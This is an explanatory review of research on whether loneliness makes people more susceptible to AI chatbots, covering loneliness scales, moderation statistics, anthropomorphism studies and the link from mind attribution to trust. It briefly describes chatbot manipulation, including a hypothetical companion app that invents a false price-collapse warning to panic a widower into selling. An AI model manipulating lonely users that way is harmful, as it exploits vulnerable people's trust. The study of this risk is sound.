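# Loneliness and Susceptibility to Influence by AI Chatbots

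## What it means to say that loneliness changes AI influence

AI chatbots can change what people believe and decide to do, but they influence some users more than others. Loneliness is one proposed reason for the difference. According to this proposal, a lonely person lacks human company and so more readily sees thoughts and feelings in a chatbot. The person then grows attached to the chatbot, comes to trust it, and begins to take its advice simply because it came from the chatbot. If the advice is bad, or if a company has built the product to sell things or hold attention, the lonely user suffers harm that a less lonely user would have avoided. A developer who tested the same chatbot on a broad sample and looked only at the average result could miss this harm.

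Each link in that chain is a separate claim, and evidence for one does little to support the next. A survey may show that lonely people attribute more of a mind to chatbots without showing whether they believe what the chatbots tell them.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. Mind attribution is the form of anthropomorphism that involves attributing thoughts, intentions, feelings or consciousness. A user who calls a chatbot "she" out of habit anthropomorphises it a little but may not attribute a mind to it. Some chatbots are general assistants, while others, such as Replika and Character.AI, are companion apps designed for a continuing personal relationship. A relationship-seeking AI is a chatbot of either kind that expresses personality and feeling and acts to build a bond with the user.

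### Loneliness and its neighbours

Loneliness is the felt gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. It affects one in six people worldwide, according to the World Health Organization's news release *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025). Social isolation means having few social contacts, whether or not the person minds. A married office worker with a full diary can still be lonely. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) compared loneliness with marital status, living arrangements, volunteering and a few other rough signs of isolation among 2,182 older Americans. Every sign of isolation was associated with greater loneliness, but none accounted for more than 5 per cent of the variation in it.

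Desire for connection is the motive to form or restore social bonds. Loneliness presumably strengthens it, but a person can have one without the other. *Loneliness, belonging and psychosomatic complaints across late adolescence and young adulthood*, a Swedish cohort study, cites evidence that the wish to belong is stronger in some people than in others, and that its strength may alter how they experience loneliness. This complicates the chain, because the desire for connection is what would lead somebody to a chatbot, and a person who has given up on company might score as very lonely without feeling that desire.

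Attachment anxiety is a lasting worry about being rejected or abandoned by people one is close to. Even someone with a devoted partner can have a lot of it. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) measured loneliness and attachment anxiety in 666 Chinese adults who used companion apps or similar chatbots. The loneliness questions included "How often do you feel isolated from others?", and the attachment-anxiety statements included "I worry about being abandoned by people I care about." The two sets scored 0.62 on an index of overlap, where values near 1 would mean that they measured the same thing, so the traits are distinct but overlap considerably.

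Depression is the hardest related condition to separate from loneliness. Hughes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between loneliness and depressive symptoms, and *The association between feelings of loneliness and the number of social relationships*, a study of German adults, cites a correlation of 0.50 from earlier work. Part of this is an artefact of measurement, since a widely used depression questionnaire includes the item "I felt lonely", and Hughes and colleagues used a short form of it. But the overlap does not come only from that item. *Loneliness Is Associated with Depressive Affect, But Not with Most Other Symptoms* (von Känel, Weilenmann and Spiller, 2021) used a different depression questionnaire with 2,007 people and found that loneliness explained 26 per cent of the variation in total scores, almost all of it through depressed mood. If lonely people turn out to be easier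 for a chatbot to sway, low mood could therefore be the reason, and researchers have to measure it and rule it out.

### How researchers measure loneliness

The standard measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Russell, Peplau and Cutrona published the revised version in 1980. It has 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "There are people I feel close to". Respondents rate how often they feel that way, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores for the positive statements and add up all 20, for a total between 20 and 80. None of the statements contains the word "lonely", so people can score high without calling themselves lonely.

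Twenty items are too many for a telephone survey, so Hughes and colleagues cut the scale to three questions about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, each with three possible answers. In a second sample of 229 people in the Chicago area, scores on the short scale correlated 0.82 with scores on the full one. The short scale runs from 3 to 9, and the average in the national sample was 3.89. Most people score near the bottom, so an ordinary sample of adults contains relatively few who are very lonely.

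These scales mostly capture lasting loneliness. Hughes and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores one year apart. But almost everybody is lonely at some time, such as after a move or a bereavement, and recovers. Researchers have not agreed on when passing loneliness becomes chronic. One early definition put the line at two years. *A Moment Versus a Lifetime* (Heu, 2025), which draws on 53 interviews from six countries, replaces the two categories with four: transient, recurrent, prolonged and chronic.

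Experimenters can also induce loneliness temporarily. In *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023) had 30 women spend eight hours alone in a laboratory room without phone or internet. The women rated their loneliness about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their desire for social contact about 14 points higher, than on a similar day when they had calls with friends and family. A quicker method uses suggestion. In an experiment in *Combating Loneliness With Nostalgia*, some participants answered items worded to invite agreement ("I sometimes feel left out") and then read that their loneliness was well above the national average. Others answered items worded to invite disagreement ("I always feel left out") and read that their loneliness was very low.

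Briefly induced loneliness may not affect people in the same way as loneliness that has lasted for years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Saporta, Scheele and colleagues (2021), in *Opposing Association of Situational and Chronic Loneliness with Interpersonal Distance*, asked 479 people to imagine approaching, or being approached by, a friend or a stranger on a screen, and to stop the movement at a comfortable distance. People with higher chronic loneliness, measured by UCLA scores, preferred more distance, while people whom the pandemic had made lonelier preferred less. Both correlations were weak (0.16 and 0.11 in size). The review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* describes an experiment in which short-term isolation made people crave company, but less so if they were already chronically lonely. None of this work involved chatbots. Perhaps chronically lonely people keep their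 distance from other humans but feel no such caution with a machine, which cannot reject them in the same way. Still, results from induced loneliness cannot be applied to lasting loneliness without further evidence.

### Four kinds of influence and reliance

Persuasion is changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can scrutinise. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deference is adopting a chatbot's judgement or advice because the chatbot gave it. Emotional dependence is needing a chatbot for emotional stability, and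 feeling distressed without it or struggling to cut down.

Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every evening and is wondering whether to sell his house. If the app compares the cost of upkeep with his pension, and he checks the sums and sells, it has persuaded him rationally. If it generates a false warning that prices in his street are about to collapse, and he sells in a panic, it has manipulated him. If it recommends selling without giving a reason, and he sells because he trusts its judgement, he has deferred to it. Deferring need not be foolish, since people often defer to surveyors and doctors, but how well it serves him depends on the quality of the advice. He may also be emotionally dependent on the app, losing sleep whenever its servers go down, even if he has never mentioned the house to it. Such dependence creates an opportunity for influence, but it doesn't show that the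 app has influenced him.

Experiments usually measure how much a belief changes, not why it changes. Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate a belief from 0 to 100, exchange at least five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side, and rate the belief again. A comparison group read information cards that also leaned one way. A six-point shift on this scale might come from sound evidence, a trick or deference, and the size of the shift does not show which. The researchers therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative cues in the model's messages separately.

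### Moderation

The claim that loneliness changes AI influence is a claim that loneliness is a moderator, a variable that changes the size of another variable's effect. *The Individual as Moderator of Variable Relations* gives the example of a headache drug whose effect varies with how much alcohol the patient has drunk. The usual way to write such a relation is a regression equation with a product term:

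Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·L + b3·(T×L)

Y is agreement with some proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. T is 1 for people who talk to the chatbot about the proposal and 0 for people who do not. L is 1 for lonely people and 0 for everybody else. The coefficient b0 is the average agreement of people who are not lonely and have not talked to the chatbot, and b1 is how much a conversation raises their agreement. b2 is the gap in average agreement between lonely people and others when neither group has talked to the chatbot. The moderation is b3, the extra shift that a conversation produces in lonely people compared with others.

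Suppose that b0 is 50, b1 is 3, b2 is 4 and b3 is 3.

| | No conversation | Conversation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Lonely people | 54 | 60 | 6 |

The chatbot shifts lonely users by 6 points and other users by 3, so b3, the difference between the shifts, is 3 points. If one user in six is lonely, the average shift is 3.5 points, which doesn't show that lonely users shift twice as far as the others.

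With a full UCLA score in place of the simple split, b3 becomes the extra shift for each point of loneliness. A value of 0.1 would mean that somebody who scores 60 moves 3 points further than somebody who scores 30. (In that version b1 describes a person with a score of zero, which the scale does not allow, so researchers generally subtract the sample average from everyone's score first.)

Liu and colleagues estimated an interaction term, but for dependence rather than persuasion. In place of T, they used a rating of how far the chatbot satisfied users' needs for autonomy, competence and closeness. Users whose needs were better satisfied were also more dependent on the chatbot, with a slope of 0.23 among the less lonely and 0.41 among the more lonely. The interaction coefficient was 0.086. Among users of the five companion and character apps named in the survey, it was 0.057, with a confidence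 interval that included zero. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it cannot show whether the loneliness or the dependence came first.

A reliable estimate of b3 from a proper experiment would show that lonely people shift more, but not whether loneliness itself is the reason. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to the chatbot, but they cannot randomly assign long-term loneliness. The larger shift could instead be due to depression, which often accompanies loneliness.

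### What can pass for moderation

Lonely people may already hold different views before they talk to a chatbot. In the table, lonely people who talked to the chatbot score 7 points higher than other people who did, but 4 of those points would be there without the chatbot. This problem is especially serious in surveys that include only chatbot users, because T equals 1 for everybody. The equation then reduces to Y = (b0 + b1) + (b2 + b3)·L, and no statistical technique can estimate b2 and b3 separately without further information.

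Measuring beliefs before and after the conversation removes most of this problem, but not all of it. Suppose a chatbot argues for full agreement, a rating of 100, and moves every user one tenth of the way there. If lonely users start at 40 and other users start at 70, the lonely users shift by 6 points and the others by 3. The equation then gives a b3 of 3, even though the chatbot moved everyone by the same fraction of the remaining distance. Comparing lonely users with others who started at the same rating would show that the difference comes from the starting ratings.

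Lonely people may also use chatbots more. Suppose each conversation shifts any user by half a point and the shifts add up. If lonely users have ten conversations a month and others have four, then after a month the lonely users have moved 5 points and the others 2. The gap is again 3 points, but it comes from greater exposure, because lonely users are no more susceptible in each conversation than anyone else. If a researcher records only whether people use a chatbot at all, the extra conversations will show up in b3 and look like susceptibility. The difference matters in practice because a limit on hours of use would close a gap that comes from exposure but might do little about one that arises within each conversation.

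A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another is not evidence of moderation. In a study from another field, *Gender differences in the association between adverse childhood experiences and impulsivity*, Alghamdi (2026) surveyed 379 Saudi adults. Women reported more adverse childhood experiences than men, 2.24 against 1.75 on average. These experiences correlated significantly with four of five kinds of impulsivity among women, but with only one among men. Alghamdi tested the difference between the sexes directly and found no significant interaction for any of the five, so the separate correlations do not establish that women were more vulnerable. Researchers who analyse lonely and non-lonely chatbot users separately could likewise mistake such a pattern for evidence that loneliness changes a chatbot's influence.

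Finally, loneliness may act through a mediator, a variable through which an effect passes. Lonely people might sleep badly, and bad sleep might make them gloomier about the proposal whether or not they use a chatbot. That path is part of b2. Extra chatbot use is also a mediator if loneliness leads to more conversations and those conversations change beliefs. The same variable can be a mediator or a moderator, depending on the causal question. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with social support, which is a moderator when it weakens the link between depressive symptoms and suicidality, and a mediator when a community programme reduces loneliness by increasing social support.

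The chain from loneliness to harm combines the two ideas. Loneliness would have to raise mind attribution, and mind attribution would have to increase the effect of a conversation, perhaps through attachment and trust. Suppose lonely users rate a chatbot's mind 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than other users do, and each point on that scale adds 2 points to the shift in belief. Lonely users' beliefs would then shift by an extra 3 points (1.5 × 2), which is the b3 of the worked example. If either number were zero, this route would add nothing to b3.

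## Whether lonely people see more mind in machines

The first step in the argument is the claim that loneliness makes people attribute more of a mind to machines. Psychologists proposed this as part of a general theory of anthropomorphism, well before anyone could talk to a large language model. They first tested it in studies of how people viewed alarm clocks, pets and gods.

### The three-factor theory

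In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three causes to explain why people anthropomorphise at some times and not at others. One is knowledge about humans. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they try to make sense of an animal or an object. Eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger it, as Epley explained in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. Another cause is the wish to understand and predict what things will do. A driver whose car stalls on random mornings may call it moody because a mood would explain the stalling. The last cause is the wish for social connection, since only something with a mind can be company.

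The prediction about loneliness comes from this last cause. If loneliness strengthens people's desire for connection, it should make them look for company in more places and notice human-like cues that others overlook. Because only something with a mind can be company, they should also be readier to see a mind in what they find. Lonelier people should therefore anthropomorphise the same object more than less lonely people do.

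On this account, loneliness increases desire for connection, which in turn increases anthropomorphism. Researchers can therefore test more than a single correlation. Making people feel lonely should increase anthropomorphism, and reminding them of people who love them should reduce it. Desire for connection should also predict anthropomorphism at least as well as loneliness does, because it is the more direct cause. The link between loneliness and desire for connection is the weakest step, since a person can have one without the other.

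A chatbot also differs from an alarm clock on the other two causes. Its fluent sentences bring knowledge about people to mind for every user, lonely or not, and few users can predict what it will write next. Loneliness might add little to these effects, or it might matter more than it does with gadgets. The theory is compatible with either, so results from gadgets do not show which is true of chatbots.

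### Gadgets, gods and pets

Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) reported three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*. In the first, they measured participants' lasting loneliness with three questions and introduced them to unusual gadgets. *The Psychology of Exile*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two of these: Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that its owner has to chase around the room, and Pillow Mate, a torso-shaped pillow that can give programmed hugs. Participants rated each gadget on human traits, such as having "a mind of its own", and on ordinary ones, such as efficiency. Lonelier participants rated the gadgets higher on the human traits.

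This study had only 20 participants, according to a review by the psychologist John Protzko published with *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* (Chambers, 2022). With 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and even then the plausible range for the true value runs from roughly zero to 0.74. Because only large effects reach significance in studies this small, their significant results tend to overstate the true effect.

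The other two studies induced loneliness. In one, the researchers told some participants that they were the type to end up alone, then asked about belief in supernatural agents such as God. In the other, undergraduates watched film clips and tried to empathise with the main character. Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural* reports that the loneliness clip came from "Cast Away", a film about a man stranded on an island, and that other clips induced two other emotional states. The students then answered questions about pets and religious figures. Participants in the lonely conditions anthropomorphised more or reported stronger belief, and the film study suggested that bad moods in general do not have this effect.

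Epley and colleagues induced loneliness when they asked about gods and pets, but not when they asked about gadgets. Their evidence about machines is the correlation from 20 people. Gods and pets are also hard to compare to a chatbot, because believing that God exists is different from seeing a mind in an object, and most people already think dogs have some kind of mind.

*Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci, 2016) repeated the gadget study online with 178 people and added an experiment. Some participants thought of someone important to them whom they could trust. They listed six of that person's traits, imagined being with them and wrote a few sentences about it. The others did the same for an acquaintance. Both groups then rated four gadgets, including Clocky. Lonelier people again saw more human traits in the gadgets, and people who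 had thought of someone close saw fewer than those who had thought of an acquaintance.

That result is the best experimental support for the theory as it applies to gadgets, but its meaning is not quite settled. The study had no group that skipped the exercise, so it is unclear whether thinking of a loved one lowered the ratings or thinking of an acquaintance raised them. Bartz and colleagues also found that attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did, while attachment avoidance, a tendency to keep emotional distance, did not predict it. In Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, Bartz took this pattern as a sign that an intense need for support drives the effect. If she is right, how urgently people want company matters more than whether they lack it.

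### The failed replication

In the largest of these tests, *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) surveyed 885 Americans recruited online and found "weak-to-no empirical support" for the claim that lonelier people anthropomorphise more. They used the gadgets from the original study and a longer version of its loneliness measure, and added questions about pets and supernatural beings.

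Their study was a Registered Report, so reviewers approved the hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the editor's published recommendation, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Chambers (2024) confirms that none of the data existed until after that approval. The researchers therefore could not drop a disappointing result or choose their analyses after seeing the data. The sample of 885 people was also large enough to give the study about an 85 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of only 0.10.

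The quality of the measurements is a better reason for doubt. Many participants gave the gadgets the lowest possible ratings. These floor responses hide differences between people, because someone who finds the idea of a clock with a mind absurd and someone who half entertains it may both tick the bottom box. The measures intended to capture anthropomorphism also correlated poorly with one another, so they may not have measured the same thing.

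Noisy measurement shrinks a correlation in a way that a standard formula describes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30, the loneliness scale has a reliability of 0.9 and the gadget ratings have a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation would then be 0.30 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.18, which a sample of 885 would detect almost every time. A true correlation of 0.10 would shrink to 0.06, which the same sample would miss more than half the time. If many people gave the lowest possible rating, the observed correlation could be smaller still. Xiao and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against a moderate link between lasting loneliness and anthropomorphism, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

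Their ratings were, however, sensitive enough to detect another pattern that the theory predicts. People who felt they could control a gadget anthropomorphised it less, as expected if anthropomorphism comes partly from a wish to understand and predict.

The replication may also have failed because the gadgets were dated. An alarm clock that runs away may have seemed uncanny in 2008 but quaint to people who had since talked to their phones. Protzko, who also reviewed the finished replication, called this kind of objection a trap, because critics can dismiss a null result either by calling the old materials outdated or by saying that a study with updated materials is no longer a replication. The researchers agreed in *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* (2024), but accepted that the old gadgets might have contributed to the result. They could not check whether their participants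 rated the gadgets lower than the original participants did, because Epley and colleagues had not reported the average gadget ratings.

Bartz and colleagues also used Clocky, eight years after the original study, and found the link. If age explains the failure, the gadgets must have lost their effect between Bartz's study and 2023 or so, when Xiao and colleagues collected their data. That is possible, because so much talking technology arrived in those years, but it would make the theory less useful here. We could not learn much about chatbots from a link that disappears once people get used to a device, because many people now use chatbots every day.

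Xiao and colleagues tested only correlations with lasting loneliness, so their result neither strengthens nor weakens the evidence from experiments that induced loneliness. People who feel lonely briefly may look for company, but after years of loneliness they may come to expect rejection and stop looking.

### Inducing loneliness in the laboratory

In *Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy*, Powers, Worsham and colleagues (2014) studied whether people judge a face to be alive, which is a more basic judgement than whether it has a mind. They blended pictures of dolls and statues with similar human faces, in nine steps from 0 to 100 per cent human, and asked students to sort the blends into animate and inanimate. On average, a face had to be about 69 per cent human before students consistently judged it animate. Among the 29 students in the first study, those with a stronger need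 to belong tended to have a lower threshold (a correlation of −0.37, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to −0.01). The need-to-belong questionnaire measures how much people want acceptance and company, not how lonely they are.

In the second study, 42 students filled in a personality questionnaire and received false feedback. The researchers told some of them that their future lives would be isolated and lonely, and told the others to expect lasting, stable relationships. Students who expected isolation judged blends of doll and human faces to be alive once they were 66 per cent human, compared with 73 per cent for the others. This 7-point gap is a large effect by the usual standards (standardised difference 0.83), but its confidence interval ran from 2 to 13 points. The students who expected isolation also reported a somewhat worse mood. The bigger difficulty is that this task differs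 from using a chatbot. A blended face might really be a person, and it makes sense for someone who wants company to check, whereas chatbot users generally know that they are dealing with a machine.

Robots are more like chatbots, and experiments with them have had conflicting results. Eyssel and Reich found that people who recalled an episode of loneliness or exclusion attributed more mind to a humanoid robot than people who recalled a neutral episode. Penner and Eyssel (2022), in *Germ-Free Robotic Friends*, later tried a similar method online with 138 German-speaking adults during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. One group wrote about being excluded, another about a pleasant time with someone close, and a third about the previous day. Everyone then looked at a picture of NAO, a small humanoid robot, and imagined a conversation with it.

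The writing task made people feel more excluded: the exclusion group rated their sense of exclusion at 4.98 out of 7, against 2.68 for people who had described the previous day. But it did not affect how much agency (the capacity to plan and exercise self-control) or experience (the capacity to feel things such as fear and pleasure) they attributed to the robot. Penner and Eyssel suggest that people may not bother to seek connection with a robot they do not expect to meet.

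They also asked participants how lonely they were and how lonely they had been before the pandemic. People whose loneliness had increased attributed slightly more agency to the robot (a correlation of 0.22) but no more experience. People who had been lonely before the pandemic saw the robot as less warm (−0.20) and wanted a shorter conversation with it. The researchers tested many such exploratory correlations, so any one of them could be due to chance. Still, the pattern resembles Saporta and colleagues' finding that chronically lonely people kept more distance from others, while people whom the pandemic had made lonelier kept less.

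Dang and Liu (2024), in *Social Connectedness Promotes Robot Anthropomorphism*, found the opposite of what the theory predicts. In three studies with 599 people in China, greater social connectedness led people to anthropomorphise robots more. In the first study, people in the more connected group saw robots as more human-like than did both a control group and a group that the researchers had made to feel disconnected (NextShark, *Socially connected people are likelier to see robots as having human traits*). Dang and Liu propose that people anthropomorphise out of interest in the social world, which comes more easily to those who feel secure in it. Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, points out that these participants also never dealt with a real robot.

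This is hard to reconcile with Bartz and colleagues' experiment, where a reminder of closeness reduced anthropomorphism. The studies differ in country, method and object, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. People may also have both motives, with need stronger in some settings and curiosity in others. In that case, the effect of induced loneliness could be positive, negative or near zero depending on the machine, and a result from a picture of NAO would be a poor basis for predicting how people respond to Replika.

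### From gadgets to companion apps

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested the prediction with 183 adults recruited online. They randomly assigned them to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games, took part on more than six days a week on average and sent screenshots as proof.

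On the first day, before anyone knew their task, participants filled in a 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. They also rated three statements about how much they wanted or needed company, support and someone to talk to "right now". After 7, 14 and 21 days they answered 22 questions about Replika or the games, such as whether Replika "has consciousness of itself". The questions covered experience, agency, consciousness and general human-likeness, so they measure something somewhat broader than mind attribution.

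Guingrich and Graziano had predicted, before collecting the data, that both loneliness and desire for connection would go with greater anthropomorphism. Only desire for connection did. These are the correlations between the first-day scores and later anthropomorphism:

| | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, Replika | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Desire for connection, Replika | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
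| Loneliness, word games | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Desire for connection, word games | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The trial randomised the task but not desire for connection. The correlation of 0.40 within one arm is therefore observational, and something else about people who want company could explain it. The word games help to rule out one alternative, which is that some people agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire. Those people would report both a strong wish for company and a belief that Wordle is conscious, so the two answers should also correlate among the players, but that correlation was only 0.07. A comparison of the two correlations gives a p value of roughly 0.03, so the difference is probably real, though the evidence is not overwhelming.

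Distress is harder to rule out, because somebody who needs support "right now" may be having a bad month. Guingrich and Graziano looked for other predictors among 29 first-day measures. One model kept 20 of them and explained 75 per cent of the variation in anthropomorphism, but 20 predictors will fit a good deal of noise in a sample of 78. A stricter method, which drops weak predictors, kept six. Desire for connection was one of them, but its coefficient was only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a positive personal attitude to AI and 0.11 for a prior belief that AI has agency. People's existing views of AI may have mattered more than their need for company.

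The absence of a correlation with loneliness is also inconclusive, because with 78 people, an observed correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the UCLA scale misses the motivation to engage with others, and that earlier experiments meant to induce loneliness may have induced desire for connection instead. That would reconcile much of the evidence, including the strong result for attachment anxiety in Bartz and colleagues' study. But the explanation was proposed after the fact, and this trial did not manipulate loneliness or desire for connection.

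Three weeks with Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, but the Replika group had a stronger desire for connection than the players after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and two weeks, though not after three. A wish for company may lead people to see a mind in the app, but the app may also temporarily increase that wish.

Guingrich and Graziano then asked whether anthropomorphism mediates the association between desire for connection and social impact. Participants rated how far their task had helped or harmed their social life and close relationships, and the researchers scored the size of the reported impact, whether good or bad. In the Replika group, each extra point of desire for connection was associated with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism, and each extra point of anthropomorphism with 0.30 points more impact. Multiplying these gives an indirect association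 of 0.16, out of a total of 0.29. The chain from loneliness to harm requires a path like this, but the outcome here was people's own opinion of how the chatbot had affected their relationships, and most who saw Replika as human-like thought it had helped. The trial did not measure whether Replika changed participants' beliefs or whether they took its advice.

When the researchers sorted Replika users by loneliness, mental health conditions, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health, the 31 more vulnerable users reported no greater impact than the other 47. With groups that small, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference.

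In contrast, Liu and colleagues' survey of 666 Chinese users found a correlation between loneliness and seeing a companion app as human-like. The correlation was 0.19, so loneliness accounted for about 3.5 per cent of the variation. The sample is large enough to put the true correlation for such users between about 0.11 and 0.26. This range overlaps with the range from the Replika trial, so the two results do not contradict each other.

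The researchers used six questions to ask whether the app looked like a real person, expressed itself naturally, understood subtle meanings and emotions, and seemed to care about the user, but they did not ask whether it was conscious. A user could agree that the app responds well to emotions, as many chatbots do, without believing that it feels anything. The researchers also recruited through online communities for companion-app users, and people who found nothing human in these apps had probably left those communities. Attachment anxiety overlapped with perceived human-likeness slightly less than loneliness did (0.14 against 0.20 on the index of overlap), whereas Bartz and colleagues found the opposite order for gadgets.

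### How much of the link stands

The evidence allows at most a small link between lasting loneliness and seeing mind in machines. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between loneliness and ratings of human-likeness. If both are roughly normally distributed, the loneliest sixth of users would give ratings about a third of a standard deviation higher, on average, than everybody else, or half a point on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. The worked example of the chain assumed a gap of 1.5 points in mind attribution, which produced an extra shift in belief of 3 points. A gap of half a point would reduce that extra shift to 1 point, still assuming that seeing more mind in a chatbot makes it more persuasive.

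Induced loneliness has some effect on how people judge faces, pets and gods. Experiments on machines have had mixed results, and they used pictures and descriptions instead of conversation. These experiments give no firm reason to expect that a person who becomes lonely after a move or a bereavement will start to see more mind in a chatbot, although the pandemic correlations make the possibility worth testing.

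Desire for connection is the best-supported predictor of seeing a mind in a machine. It predicted anthropomorphism of Replika at every survey, and the face studies and the results on attachment anxiety are consistent with it. But the only direct estimate for a chatbot comes from 78 people, and it could reflect distress or existing attitudes to AI. An experiment that strengthened or satisfied people's desire for connection before they talked to a chatbot would show whether the desire itself matters. A developer who screened users with a loneliness scale might miss those most inclined to see a mind in the product, because in the Replika trial three questions about desire for connection predicted anthropomorphism better than the 20-item UCLA scale.

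## Whether seeing a mind in a chatbot leads people to defer to it

Lonely people may see more of a mind in a chatbot, but this exposes them to more influence only if seeing a mind makes people more likely to follow the chatbot's advice. The worked example of the chain assumed that it does, at a rate of 2 points of belief for each point of mind attribution. Many critics of human-like AI share the assumption. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, for example, warns that users who falsely attribute mental states to language models may trust them when they should not.

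Research on older technology gives some support to the assumption that seeing a mind in a chatbot leads people to defer to it. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites studies in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had a name, a gender and a voice, even though none of these affected how well the cars drove. But a voice may make a car seem more intelligent, friendlier, or both, and the trust may come from only one of those impressions.

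### Competence and experience

People attribute two broad kinds of mental capacity to machines, competence and experience. Competence covers thinking, knowing, remembering and planning, and is close to the agency that Penner and Eyssel asked about in their robot study. Experience is again the capacity to feel, and people's judgements about consciousness correlate mostly with it. In the summer of 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 American adults to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The ten competence items averaged 59 and the ten experience items 12. On a separate question about consciousness, 43 per cent gave the lowest answer.

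These attributions could affect trust in different ways. Someone who asks whether a tenancy agreement allows a rent increase needs an adviser that can read and reason, so believing the chatbot is competent is a reason to accept its answer, but believing it has feelings is not. Believing it has feelings might even be a reason for doubt because, as Colombatto and colleagues suggest, people may think of an emotional machine as volatile or biased. Feelings could matter more if the question is whether to leave an unhappy marriage, since many people would want that advice from someone who knows what unhappiness is like.

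People who want company have a reason to attribute experience (the capacity to feel) to a chatbot, because a friend has to be able to care. Wanting company does not give them an obvious reason to think that the chatbot knows more about, for example, tenancy law. If loneliness affects mind attribution at all, it may therefore affect how much experience people attribute to a chatbot, which has less to do with whether they trust its advice.

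### Treating a machine as a person without believing that it is one

People often respond socially to computers that they know are machines. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, describe the classic finding that people rate a computer's performance more favourably when they fill in the questionnaire on that computer than when they use paper or another computer. They do this out of politeness, although few of them would say that the computer has feelings.

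What people say they believe about a chatbot's consciousness depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. On a five-point scale, 75 per cent rated it towards the "conscious" end. But when asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Participants wrote instead about the flow of the conversation, how well the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied. The philosophy paper *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that identical statements about a chatbot's consciousness can express different states of mind, since one user may mean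 the words literally while another is playing along.

Lee and Hahn tried to measure both the automatic response and the stated belief. Their 137 Korean participants discussed a stressful event in their relationships with a scripted chatbot called Allen, then rated statements such as "I felt that Allen was able to think by itself". The average rating was 2.9 out of 7. Participants then saw a cartoon in which Allen claims to like an unwanted gift, and explained why Allen did so. Eighty-three gave a reason that involved thoughts or feelings, such as not wanting to hurt the giver, while the rest gave reasons such as the algorithm. The cartoon is an imperfect test, because people often explain the behaviour of fictional characters in terms of motives.

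A lonely user might therefore deny that a chatbot has a mind and still defer to it out of social habit. A questionnaire about beliefs would not detect this deference, which is one reason to look for studies that record what people do.

### From a mind to trust

The argument that mind attribution leads to deference has several steps:

1. The user sees a mind in the chatbot.
2. Something with a mind can understand the user.
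3. Something with a mind can mean well.
4. An adviser that understands the user and means well deserves trust.
5. So the user trusts the chatbot and takes its advice.

This reasoning has two gaps. The first is that anything that can mean well can also mean harm, so the user must also believe that the chatbot is on their side. Seeing a mind in it does not create that belief, although attachment might. The second is that an adviser can be understanding and kind and still be wrong. People know this about their relatives, and may love a brother without trusting him to manage their pension. Nor does trust require kindness, since people trust calculators without thinking of them as kind.

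### Whether understanding and warmth raise trust

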